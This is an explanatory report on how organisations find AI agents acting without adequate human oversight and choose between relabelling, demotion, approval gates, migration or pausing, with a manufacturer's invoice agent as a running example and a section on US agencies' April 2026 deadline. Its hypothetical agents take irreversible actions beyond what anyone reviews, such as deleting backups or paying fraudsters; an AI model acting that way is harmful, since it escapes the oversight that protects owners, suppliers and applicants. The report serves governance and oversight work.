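# AI systems acting without adequate oversight in high-risk work: how organisations find them and choose between reclassifying, adding human approval and migrating

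## What makes oversight inadequate, and what can be done about it

An AI agent is software, usually running on a language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. It may search files, write to databases, send messages or move money. Companies and public bodies now give agents work that people used to do, and in some of that work nobody properly checks an action before it takes effect. An organisation that discovers an agent working without such checks can change its recorded risk class, limit what it may do, require a person to approve each action, move the work to another model or vendor, or switch the agent off temporarily.

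Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer receives 300 supplier invoices a day and uses an AI agent to pay them. The agent checks each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, then adds a payment to the batch that goes to the bank that afternoon. Under EU law, the software company that sold the agent is the provider, which develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The manufacturer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Paying suppliers is a high-risk workflow in the ordinary sense that an error can seriously harm people, money, rights, safety or essential operations. American and European rules each define high risk more narrowly.

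The manufacturer keeps an inventory, which lists the owner, purpose, permissions and reviewer of each of its AI systems. The reviewer for the invoice agent is an accounts clerk, who has a dashboard and plenty of other work. She officially oversees the payments, but she may not be able to stop a bad one. If the company finds a dozen systems with this problem, it also needs triage, which means ranking them by urgency and assigning each an immediate measure and a lasting remedy.

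### Consequence, autonomy and reversibility

How much harm an error does, how much the system decides alone and whether anyone can undo its actions are separate questions. A forecasting tool that advises the treasurer on how much cash to hold can cost the company millions, but it takes no action itself, and the treasurer can revise the plan a week later. An agent that books meeting rooms may act all day without approval, but a wrong booking wastes only five minutes. A script that emails a supplier when a clerk presses a button has no autonomy and rarely does harm, but nobody can unsend the email. The invoice agent can do serious harm, decides a lot alone and takes actions that are hard to undo.

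The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists reversibility and tolerance for error among the factors that affect how bad a failure would be, and autonomy among those that affect how likely a failure is.

IMDA also gives payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions. That works as a first sorting, but whether an action can be reversed also depends on how soon someone catches the error. Suppose the agent approves a €40,000 payment at 10:00 to a supplier whose bank details a fraudster has altered, and the payment batch leaves at 16:00. Until then, anyone with access can delete the payment from the batch at no cost. At 17:00, the company has to ask its bank for a recall, which may not succeed. A week later, the money has probably moved on, leaving the company to report the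 fraud to the police.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on cost as well as time. If the agent overpays 300 honest suppliers by €15 each, most would return the money on request, but each request would take more than €15 of staff time. Correcting the books also doesn't always undo the harm. If the agent wrongly rejects a small supplier's invoice and the supplier can't pay its own staff as a result, a payment three weeks later does little to repair the damage. An irreversible action is therefore one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost before the harm occurs.

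### The tests of adequate oversight

Oversight is adequate when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to stop or correct an action before it does harm, and when the stop works. These tests draw largely on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control her own actions and want to reduce the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted a version of these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and also stressed time for review. None of these conditions has a fixed threshold. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left words like "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different amounts of control.

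*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits the test of information into whether the relevant cue is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. In the fraud above, the cue is a bank account number that changed last Tuesday. A dashboard that shows only the supplier's name, the amount and a green tick hides it. If the account number is in the ninth of eleven columns, the cue is available but easy to miss. Even if a warning appears, the clerk may assume that the supplier has switched banks.

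A reviewer who checks 300 invoices in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, provided she does nothing else. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that operators do no other tasks while on oversight duty.

People overseeing AI systems need knowledge of the work at least as much as knowledge of AI. IMDA gives the example of people who have agents write software but lack the engineering background to judge the result. Similarly, a clerk who has never processed an invoice by hand may not recognise a doctored one. The EDPS checklist includes periodically testing operators' decisions without the system's help, which would expose this lack of knowledge.

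Staff can have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Client advisers could override the algorithm, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The checklist therefore includes a "stop-the-line" authority, which allows an operator who suspects a systemic fault to halt the entire system without risk of reprisal.

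Even the stop control may not work. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to influence the system a "pseudo-option", and their plainest example is a broken stop button. The invoice agent could easily have a button that stops it from reading new invoices while the batch already in the queue still goes out at four. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can, as appropriate, override an output or halt the system "in a safe state". For a payment run, a safe state would mean that someone can tell which payments have gone out and which haven't.

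A reviewer can pass all five tests and still approve things without proper scrutiny, which is why Sterz and colleagues insist that the reviewer's intentions matter too. If the manufacturer judges its clerk by how many invoices it pays on time, every payment she holds up counts against her. Some evidence suggests that such pressure matters. The EDPS reports field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

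Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, creating an illusion of control. Naming the clerk in the inventory may then do more damage than leaving the field empty, because her managers believe that someone is watching the system. Good reviewers don't make up for a bad system either. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production until it is fixed.

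### Before, during and after the action

The clerk could approve each payment before it leaves, watch the agent while it works, or review the payments afterwards. The EDPS regards oversight of the running system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But the clerk may not get the chance. An agent can prepare several payments in the time it takes to read one, and people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. If the clerk has to approve each payment first, she doesn't need to react quickly, but she still has to read what she approves.

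Reviewing decisions afterwards can reveal patterns that are hard to see when approving them one at a time. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs and gives 10% as an example, which would be 30 invoices a day at the manufacturer. If the agent gets the tax wrong on one foreign invoice in twenty, and many invoices are foreign, the auditor will see the pattern within days, while a clerk approving individual payments might never spot it. But a random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a single fraudulent payment, and the money will already have left by the time of the audit. Gaube and colleagues accordingly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which addresses patterns through retraining or redesign.

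The right moment for review therefore depends on whether the action can be reversed. IMDA's framework gives the example of Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, which scored every type of internal IT request by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between business systems, need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. This is the company's own account and it contains no error rates, but the logic is sound, because Dayos can reverse any password reset that a later review finds to be wrong.

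### A scale for autonomy

Gartner (2026), an analyst firm that sells advice to technology managers, published a scale of four autonomy levels in May. It is one usable scale among several and has no legal standing.

| Level | What the agent may do | The invoice agent at this level | Controls that Gartner recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read defined data and show results to the user who asked | Summarises an invoice for the clerk | Narrow data access, user authentication, usage logs, basic tests |
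| 2. Advise | Recommend or draft, with read-only access; people carry out the action | Drafts a payment that the clerk enters at the bank | The above, plus accuracy tests and training on when to rely on the agent |
| 3. Act with approval | Execute an action after a person has approved it | Sends a payment once the clerk agrees | Security testing, approval workflows with an audit trail, incident procedures |
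| 4. Act autonomously | Execute within set limits; people review exceptions, logs and totals | Pays every invoice that matches its order | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback, automatic cut-offs, a clear owner |

The manufacturer's agent is at level 4 with perhaps level 1 controls. Gartner blames many failures on firms that confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access, and Gartner's levels mostly describe ability to act. An agent that can pay up to €500 to known suppliers and one that can empty the company's accounts may both be at level 4. An agent can also be at different levels for different tasks. IMDA describes agents that need approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, and these would be at level 3 for large invoices and level 4 for small ones. The scale records autonomy reasonably well, but the inventory needs separate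 entries for consequence and reversibility.

### Two meanings of reclassification

When managers say they have reclassified a system, they sometimes mean only that they have relabelled it. Relabelling changes the system's recorded risk class, up or down, but not what the system can do. If the manufacturer moves its agent from "medium" to "high", the agent can still pay the same invoices. Relabelling can still matter, because a higher class may require the company to run tests or appoint a trained reviewer, and a lower one may remove those duties. A higher class adds protection only once someone carries out the duties that come with it.

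Demotion reduces what the system may do alone. The manufacturer could withdraw the agent's permission to put payments in the bank's batch and let it only draft them, which would move it from level 4 to level 2. The manufacturer should make this change in the payment software, because an agent told not to pay can still do so if it keeps its access. IMDA also prefers system-level controls to written instructions, especially when the risk is high. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents. The press release contains no method for that figure, so it is best read as a sign that analysts expect demotion to become common.

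Demotion is weakened by automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. It left the decision to officers, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating. A clerk who copies the agent's drafts into the bank's website all day may likewise accept them without checking, despite having the final say.

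### Gates, holding periods, migration and pausing

An approval gate is a control that holds a proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. In the invoice example, payments wait in a queue for the clerk. The agent reads and matches invoices as before and makes the same mistakes. A gate resembles demotion because both limit what the agent can do alone, but demotion to drafting removes the agent's access to the payment run. Behind a gate the agent may still have that access, so preventing wrong payments depends on the gate working and the clerk checking carefully.

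The clerk's attention will probably decline as requests accumulate, which is called approval fatigue. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping, but they may also indicate a good agent. The EDPS checklist has a better test, which is to plant false cases and see whether reviewers catch them. The approval step also needs a rule for when the clerk is ill. IMDA advises denying the action by default if nobody can be reached.

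A holding period delays the effect of a decision so that someone can still cancel it. The manufacturer might send each batch to the bank a day later than it does now. This wouldn't change the agent's decisions or its autonomy, but its payments would be reversible for longer. The delay only helps if someone uses the extra day, for example to check changed bank details. Otherwise, the company pays its suppliers late without any added oversight.

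Migration moves the workflow to another model, platform or vendor. This changes the kinds of error the agent makes and how often, and may change who the provider is. The agent's permissions, the missing review and the four o'clock batch stay the same unless someone changes them too. What the clerk has learned about the old agent's behaviour may no longer apply. The EDPS advises organisations to re-evaluate their oversight arrangements whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.

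Pausing the agent prevents it from making new payment errors, but doesn't recover money already sent. Invoices also keep arriving, and staff must either pay them by hand or let them wait, both of which have drawbacks. Even so, a remedy that keeps the agent running must leave the company better off than pausing it would. Pausing is only possible if some staff still know how to pay invoices themselves.

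## Finding the systems and deciding which to deal with first

A company can pause or restrict only the agents it knows about. The manufacturer knows about its invoice agent because the finance department signed a contract for it. It may not know about a clean-up script that an engineer connected to a language model, or about a feature added by an update to its recruitment software. No single record covers all of these, so whoever builds the inventory has to compare several records.

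### Where deployed systems leave traces

Purchasing records are the easiest to search. Contracts, supplier invoices and expense claims show which AI products the company pays for, which department wanted them and who signed. These records miss free tools, agents that employees build on a licence the company already holds, and software that had no AI in it when the company bought it. A contract also doesn't show whether anyone switched the product on.

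A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. An agent that works on its own usually needs one, with permissions in every system where it acts. An administrator can list the accounts that can write to the payment system, the personnel files or the production databases, and ask who is responsible for each. The administrator can usually also list the access that employees have granted themselves, for example by clicking "allow" so that a new app can read their mailbox. These lists are the most useful source for triage because they show what damage a program could do. They don't show whether the program uses AI, so a ten-year-old script and a new agent look the same, but a program that can pay suppliers without review is worth asking about either way. The method fails when an agent works under an employee's own login, because the logs then record its actions as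 the employee's.

Most agents send requests to a language model through an application programming interface (API), and the model's provider charges by volume. The bill shows which access key was used, and the company's network logs show which machines contacted the provider. A key with heavy use at three in the morning probably belongs to an agent that nobody is watching. But several projects may share one key, a model on the company's own computers produces no API bill, and a vendor's agent contacts the model from the vendor's servers. Cost is also a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do, because a tool that summarises long reports can cost more than one that pays invoices. Even Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent session, according to its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

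AI features inside bought software are harder to find, because the company never decided to buy them. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns US national banks, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises, that existing vendors may add AI functions, change the underlying model or deploy agents without changing the contract. To catch this, someone has to read each product's release notes and administrator settings, or ask the vendor in writing. The manufacturer can start with products that can send messages, make payments, or delete or reject items. It will find the functions that vendors announce, but it could easily miss an unannounced change of model.

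The remaining method is to ask the people who run the systems. They know how the work is done and what the reviewer does in practice, which the technical records don't show. Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, documented 20 working AI systems this way. In interviews of about 45 minutes, one researcher usually asked the questions while another drew the workflow as a flowchart, which the practitioner corrected. The researchers then classified each system by whether and how a person could affect its final output.

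The researchers had expected some systems with no human oversight and others in which a person either edits the output or can only accept or reject it. They also found systems whose output is sometimes final and sometimes goes to a person. They illustrate the flowchart method with an imaginary social media platform, where software removes a post if its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the post to a moderator. The flowchart makes it obvious that some posts are removed without any person seeing them. Nobody would realise this from a manager's declaration that moderators review removals, even though the declaration could be truthful.

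Declarations miss whatever owners don't know or don't want to mention. Jorgensen and colleagues sent more than 80 invitations and recruited partly through personal contacts, and people with badly run systems had little reason to volunteer. Even if a company requires its managers to answer, it can't easily make them candid. Gartner argues that heavy restrictions on simple agents slow work down and lead staff to build agents out of sight. If so, a company that punishes late declarations will probably receive fewer of them.

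Comparing the lists gives a rough estimate of how many systems are still missing. Suppose the review of access grants turns up 40 AI systems and managers declare 30, with 20 on both lists. The company has found 50 systems. The managers declared half of the systems on the access list, so if they declared half of all systems, the total is about 60 and about 10 are still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that the lists are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent that someone runs quietly under her own login is likely to be absent from both, so the number missing is probably higher than 10.

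### Banks' model inventories

Banks kept inventories of statistical models long before they had AI agents to record, because they use these models to approve loans, detect fraud and calculate how much capital they need. American regulators issued guidance on the models' risks in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2).

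According to SR 26-2, banks commonly keep information on every model in use or under development. An effective inventory contains enough detail to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The combined risk matters because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time, as could five agents that run on the same language model.

Under SR 26-2, how closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on its output) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model the bank considers immaterial may need little more than a place on the list and some monitoring, including for conditions that could make it material later. An organisation with a hundred small AI tools could sensibly do the same.

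However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The agencies call these models novel and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its ordinary risk management. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a bank ran the manufacturer's invoice agent, SR 26-2 would not cover it, whether it used a language model or fixed rules. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it does cover. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

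Despite the exclusion, examiners had begun by June 2026 to ask banks to map their use of AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, sets out a framework to help examiners assess generative and agentic systems. Its title is the federal government's new term for AI.

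The framework's approach suits agents better than materiality does. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may consider the consequence and reversibility of an action, the system's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can trace its outputs. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. In Tier 4, the lowest, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In Tier 1, the system has significant autonomy and may affect customers or money, so a bank's version of the invoice agent would probably belong there.

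The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC told examiners not to expect banks to assess themselves against it. Even so, the National Law Review's advice to banks is a useful guide to what an inventory of agents should contain. Besides owners and permissions, it recommends recording each system's provider, whether the system is live, how the bank monitors it and how the work would continue without it. The manufacturer's inventory lacks that last field, so nobody can tell from it whether the company could pause the agent at short notice.

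### What one provider found in a million tool calls

Nobody has a reliable count of agents that act without review. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of IT applications in May and June 2025 and found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. That figure combines companies only considering such agents with those already using them, and it leaves out agents the managers didn't know about. Gartner's forecast of demotions by 2027 isn't a count of existing agents.

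Anthropic's study of February 2026 is better evidence, because it examined what agents did. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' traffic on its public API. A tool call is a single request from a model to use a tool, for example to read a file, run code or send a message. Claude then used the context of each call, including the agent's instructions and the preceding conversation, to estimate whether a person was involved, whether the agent had safeguards such as restricted permissions, and whether anyone could reverse the action. It also scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

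Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8%, about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, where people can test results before releasing them. Finance, customer service and other fields each accounted for a few percent at most.

Human involvement was lower on more complex tasks, where a reviewer would have had more to check. It was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. At least in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, experienced users let the agent do more without individual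 approval.

The study's limits don't all bias its results in the same direction. Agents on other companies' models may behave differently. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But Anthropic acknowledges that a customer may review an agent's work later in a system it can't see. For example, a payment that looks unsupervised in the API traffic may still need an accountant's approval. The 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible around the API call, and the real share of reviewed actions could be higher or lower.

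Rating calls one at a time also misses risks that arise from combinations. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details at 10:00 and pays the supplier at 16:00, the first call looks easy to reverse and the second looks routine, but together they can send €40,000 to a fraudster. Anthropic also could not tell whether an action was real. It rated a group of calls that carried out cryptocurrency trades at 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk without knowing whether anyone's money had moved. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Because the sample consists of calls rather than agents, an agent that edits files a thousand times a day counts for far more than one that makes ten payments.

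The figures may also go out of date quickly. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute in which tools that take actions grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months.

### Why a low average doesn't clear one company

Suppose the manufacturer's programmers use coding agents, and the company's agents make 37,500 tool calls a day in total. In 300 of these calls, the invoice agent adds payments to the bank's batch, and nobody reviews them. If these are the only irreversible calls, they make up 0.8% of the total, the same share as in Anthropic's sample. If a person supervises every other call, human involvement is 99.2%. Both figures look excellent even though nobody reviews any of the irreversible actions.

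The figure that matters is how often an action is both irreversible and unreviewed, and Anthropic's post does not give it. In principle, anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 irreversible calls could have been unreviewed. Anthropic warns that its averages can hide the riskiest and most autonomous deployments.

The manufacturer can run a similar classification on its own logs and, unlike Anthropic, can find out which calls belong to the same invoice, whether a payment went out and whether the clerk looked at it afterwards. It should start by exporting about a month of tool calls, each with the agent's name, the tool, the system it acted on, the data it sent and the instructions the agent was following. If an agent keeps no such log, the inventory should record that as a finding.

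A company this size may have only a few dozen distinct tools. Someone who knows the work can mark by hand the ones that can take irreversible actions and note how long each action can still be cancelled. This is probably more reliable than asking a model to judge thousands of calls one at a time. Some tools will need two entries, because a message that is usually harmless when sent to a colleague may not be when sent to a customer.

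A language model can then read each call in context and decide whether a person directed or approved it. Its answer options should include "can't tell". Staff should check a few hundred of the answers, mostly those that report a person's involvement, since Anthropic's errors were of that kind. If an approval system has its own records, the company should use those instead of the model's guess.

For harmless actions, an equal sample from each agent is enough, and it keeps the coding agents from dominating the sample. The company should count every irreversible action. It needs to know how many of these each agent took last month without anyone reviewing them in time. For the invoice agent, which makes 300 payments on each of 20 working days, the number would be 6,000.

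### A triage procedure

Logs record only what an agent has done. An agent that has never deleted a supplier's record may still have permission to do so, so triage starts by checking what each agent is permitted to do.

1. List every action the agent could take with its present permissions. The list should come from the access settings, because the description of the agent's purpose may be out of date or too narrow.
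2. Mark the irreversible actions and note when each becomes final. For the invoice agent's payments, this is 16:00.
3. Name the person who reviews each marked action before it becomes final. A department is not an answer. Whoever runs the triage should sit next to the reviewer for half an hour and see what appears on her screen.
4. Look for recorded rejections. If the reviewer has never stopped or changed anything, or has nowhere to record it, treat the review as unproven.
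5. Rank the systems. Those that can take an irreversible action without a proven reviewer go first. Among them, the order depends on how much harm could build up before anyone noticed.
6. Set a measure that takes effect the same day, and name the person who will choose the lasting remedy, with a deadline.

The fourth step needs care because a reviewer has little to reject when the agent is good. Suppose the clerk could have stopped any of last month's 6,000 payments and stopped none. When something happens zero times in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n, so fewer than one payment in 2,000 is both wrong and caught by the clerk. Either the agent hardly ever makes mistakes or the clerk misses nearly all of them. Complaints from suppliers can help show which. If suppliers reported 12 wrong payments that month, the clerk missed at least 12 and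 caught none. If nobody complained, the company can plant a few false invoices, as the EDPS checklist suggests.

At the sixth step, the default is to pause the agent. A narrower measure is better if someone can put it in place before the next irreversible action is due and if it leaves the company better off than pausing would. The measure also has to fit the agent. Gartner blames many failures on companies that apply the same controls to every agent, which restricts the simple ones too much and the autonomous ones too little. Before changing anything, staff should save the agent's prompts and activity logs in case they need them to trace earlier errors.

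The table applies the procedure to four invented systems at the manufacturer.

| Rank | System | Irreversible action possible today | Reviewer | Rejections last month | Same-day measure | Lasting remedy to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage agent that removes old files | Deleting design drawings and their backups | Nobody | None | Withdraw its permission to delete | Demotion to listing files for an engineer to delete |
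| 2 | Invoice agent | Paying a fraudster; final at 16:00 | Accounts clerk with a dashboard | 0 of 6,000 | Block payments to bank accounts that changed in the past 30 days | Approval gate or holding period for risky payments |
| 3 | Screening feature in recruitment software | Rejecting a suitable applicant; final once someone else has the job | Recruiter, who sees only the applicants who pass | None possible | Switch off automatic rejection | Approval gate, after a legal check of its risk class |
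| 4 | Contract assistant | None; it only drafts text | Company lawyer, who edits and sends each draft | 31 of 80 | None | Periodic checks of a sample |

The storage agent would have come near the bottom if the company had ranked its systems by their descriptions. It tidies up old files once a week, and it does not appear in the purchasing records because an engineer built it on an existing licence. The review of service accounts showed that he had given it his team's administrator rights, which cover the backups. One bad run could halt production, and the damage might go unnoticed until someone needed a drawing. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete files would use a little more storage space. Pausing it entirely would add almost no protection, and the company would lose a useful list of old files.

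The choice is closer for the invoice agent. Pausing it would leave the clerk with 300 invoices a day to pay by hand. Blocking payments to recently changed bank accounts would stop the fraud described earlier, where the money is hardest to recover. The agent could still overpay a genuine supplier, but the company might accept that risk for a few days. If nobody can set up the block in the payment software before 16:00, the company should hold back that day's batch.

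The screening feature shows why the third step requires more than a name. The recruiter reviews applicants, but she never sees the ones the software has rejected, so she can't correct a wrong rejection. Those applicants rarely complain, and the errors could continue for years. The feature ranks below the invoice agent only because the company can reopen an application while the job is vacant. A company that considers harm to people's careers worse than financial loss could reasonably swap the two. The company can switch off automatic rejection in a few minutes, so it should do that on the first day whatever the ranking. The ranking matters more for the lasting remedies, which need time from the same few people in IT, finance and law.

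The contract assistant comes last because a lawyer demonstrably changes its drafts and it can't send anything itself. It may well run on the company's most capable model, which would put it first in a ranking by technical sophistication. If someone later lets the assistant email contracts directly to customers, it could move close to the top, so the company should repeat the triage whenever an agent's permissions change.

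## US federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

Unlike the manufacturer, US federal agencies had to do their triage partly in public, because they must publish inventories of their AI uses. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, gave them until 3 April 2026 to bring their riskiest uses up to a minimum standard or stop them. Outsiders could see some inventory entries change around the deadline.

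### The rules in M-25-21

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, valuable government assets, or access to jobs, credit or government services. For example, a model is high-impact if its score largely determines who gets a federal loan, but not if it only corrects the spelling in the letter to the applicant.

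The memo lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, federal hiring and detecting fraud against government services. An official who thinks a particular use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The agency must then publish a summary of the decision and its reasons, as far as law and government policy allow.

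An AI use can still be high-impact when a human oversees it. But under a footnote in the memo, AI can contribute to these kinds of decision without being high-impact, provided its output isn't a principal basis for them. The memo's definitions don't explain how to tell a principal basis from a minor one, and much of the argument since has been about that distinction.

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. It must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train its operators. It must provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public comment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. These practices cover much of what makes oversight adequate,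 but none limits a reviewer's workload or requires the agency to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

After a written risk assessment, the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency tracks them centrally. The agency must stop any other high-impact use that doesn't follow the practices.

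Agencies had already had time to prepare. In *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, finds many of the same practices in M-25-21 and its 2024 predecessor. The Trump administration's version is looser in places. For example, the Biden administration's memo required the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board to carry out the independent review, while M-25-21 accepts any uninvolved reviewer inside the agency.

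### What the agencies did

The fullest account of the deadline is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The news site asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and looked at the inventories some had updated. The article names 15 agencies, which the table groups by response. Some appear more than once.

| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Filled in the compliance fields | Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
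| Stopped or withdrew uses | Veterans Affairs moved four deployed uses to pre-deployment or retirement; Labor said it had paused or discontinued all non-compliant uses; NASA said it had removed them; State retired one pilot |
| Relabelled uses as not high-impact | Energy, two Microsoft Copilot products; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a records management system |
| Waived a practice | Energy, for a document search tool |
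| Kept a high-impact use with requirements still open | NASA, State, EPA |
| Published no risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Published no update | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation |

The agencies in the last row include some with the most power over individuals. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that this was no excuse because everyone knew the deadline was coming. A department that hasn't published an update may still have followed the rules, because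 M-25-21 lets agencies document their compliance internally and report it when OMB asks.

### Stopping a use

Veterans Affairs gave the most informative answer because it included numbers. If the 90 completed uses and the four withdrawn ones were all its deployed high-impact uses, it withdrew about 4% of them. In February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had counted 174 high-impact tools in development or operation at the department, so roughly 80 were probably not yet in use and will need testing and an impact assessment before deployment.

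Moving a deployed system back to pre-deployment pauses it only if staff can no longer use it. The inventory shows the new status but not whether anyone withdrew access. A switch-off date or an access log would show that.

Labor's statement is harder to check because the department's previous inventory had no risk levels, so outsiders can't tell which uses it paused, or whether it had any to pause. Its new inventory contains one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. A State Department spokesperson said that no AI use had been decommissioned, although the department's inventory lists a high-impact pilot as retired. Both could be true if the pilot ended on schedule, but then its retirement would be little evidence of the deadline's effect.

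Switching off an AI tool can also do harm. Some high-impact tools at Veterans Affairs help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. If such a tool finds growths that doctors miss, stopping its use because a form is unfinished could hurt patients. Such a case might qualify for a waiver on the first ground, that following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety.

### Relabelling

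An agency may remove a system's high-impact label because it has changed the system, for example so that the score no longer decides a case, or because it has reviewed the original label and found it wrong. It may also leave the system unchanged and remove the label to avoid the duties attached to it.

Energy's two relabelled products were in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Copilot for Microsoft 365 mostly drafts and summarises office documents, which would rarely be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety, so its first label was probably too cautious. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because its risk depends on the agents people build with it. A single label can't describe both an agent that answers questions about the canteen and one that helps decide who may enter a laboratory. FedScoop reports no change to either product, and Energy didn't respond to its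 request for comment. The published entries don't show whether anyone reconsidered Copilot Studio's risk or merely changed its label.

The EPA told FedScoop that it was confirming the status of its AI uses and checking their level of risk, so it may have corrected a mistake when it relabelled its records system. FedScoop describes no change in what the system does. The new label also doesn't show whether the system only files documents or chooses which ones to destroy, a task in which it could do much more damage.

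Both agencies published the new labels around the deadline, when the old ones would have started to impose duties. The timing could mean that the agencies wanted to avoid those duties. But many officials first read a definition carefully when a deadline arrives, so the agencies may have been correcting earlier mistakes.

Fewer labels changed than these cases suggest. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175, or about 85%, kept an equivalent label. Agencies lowered the risk label on 32 uses and raised it on eight others. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's stated reason was that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

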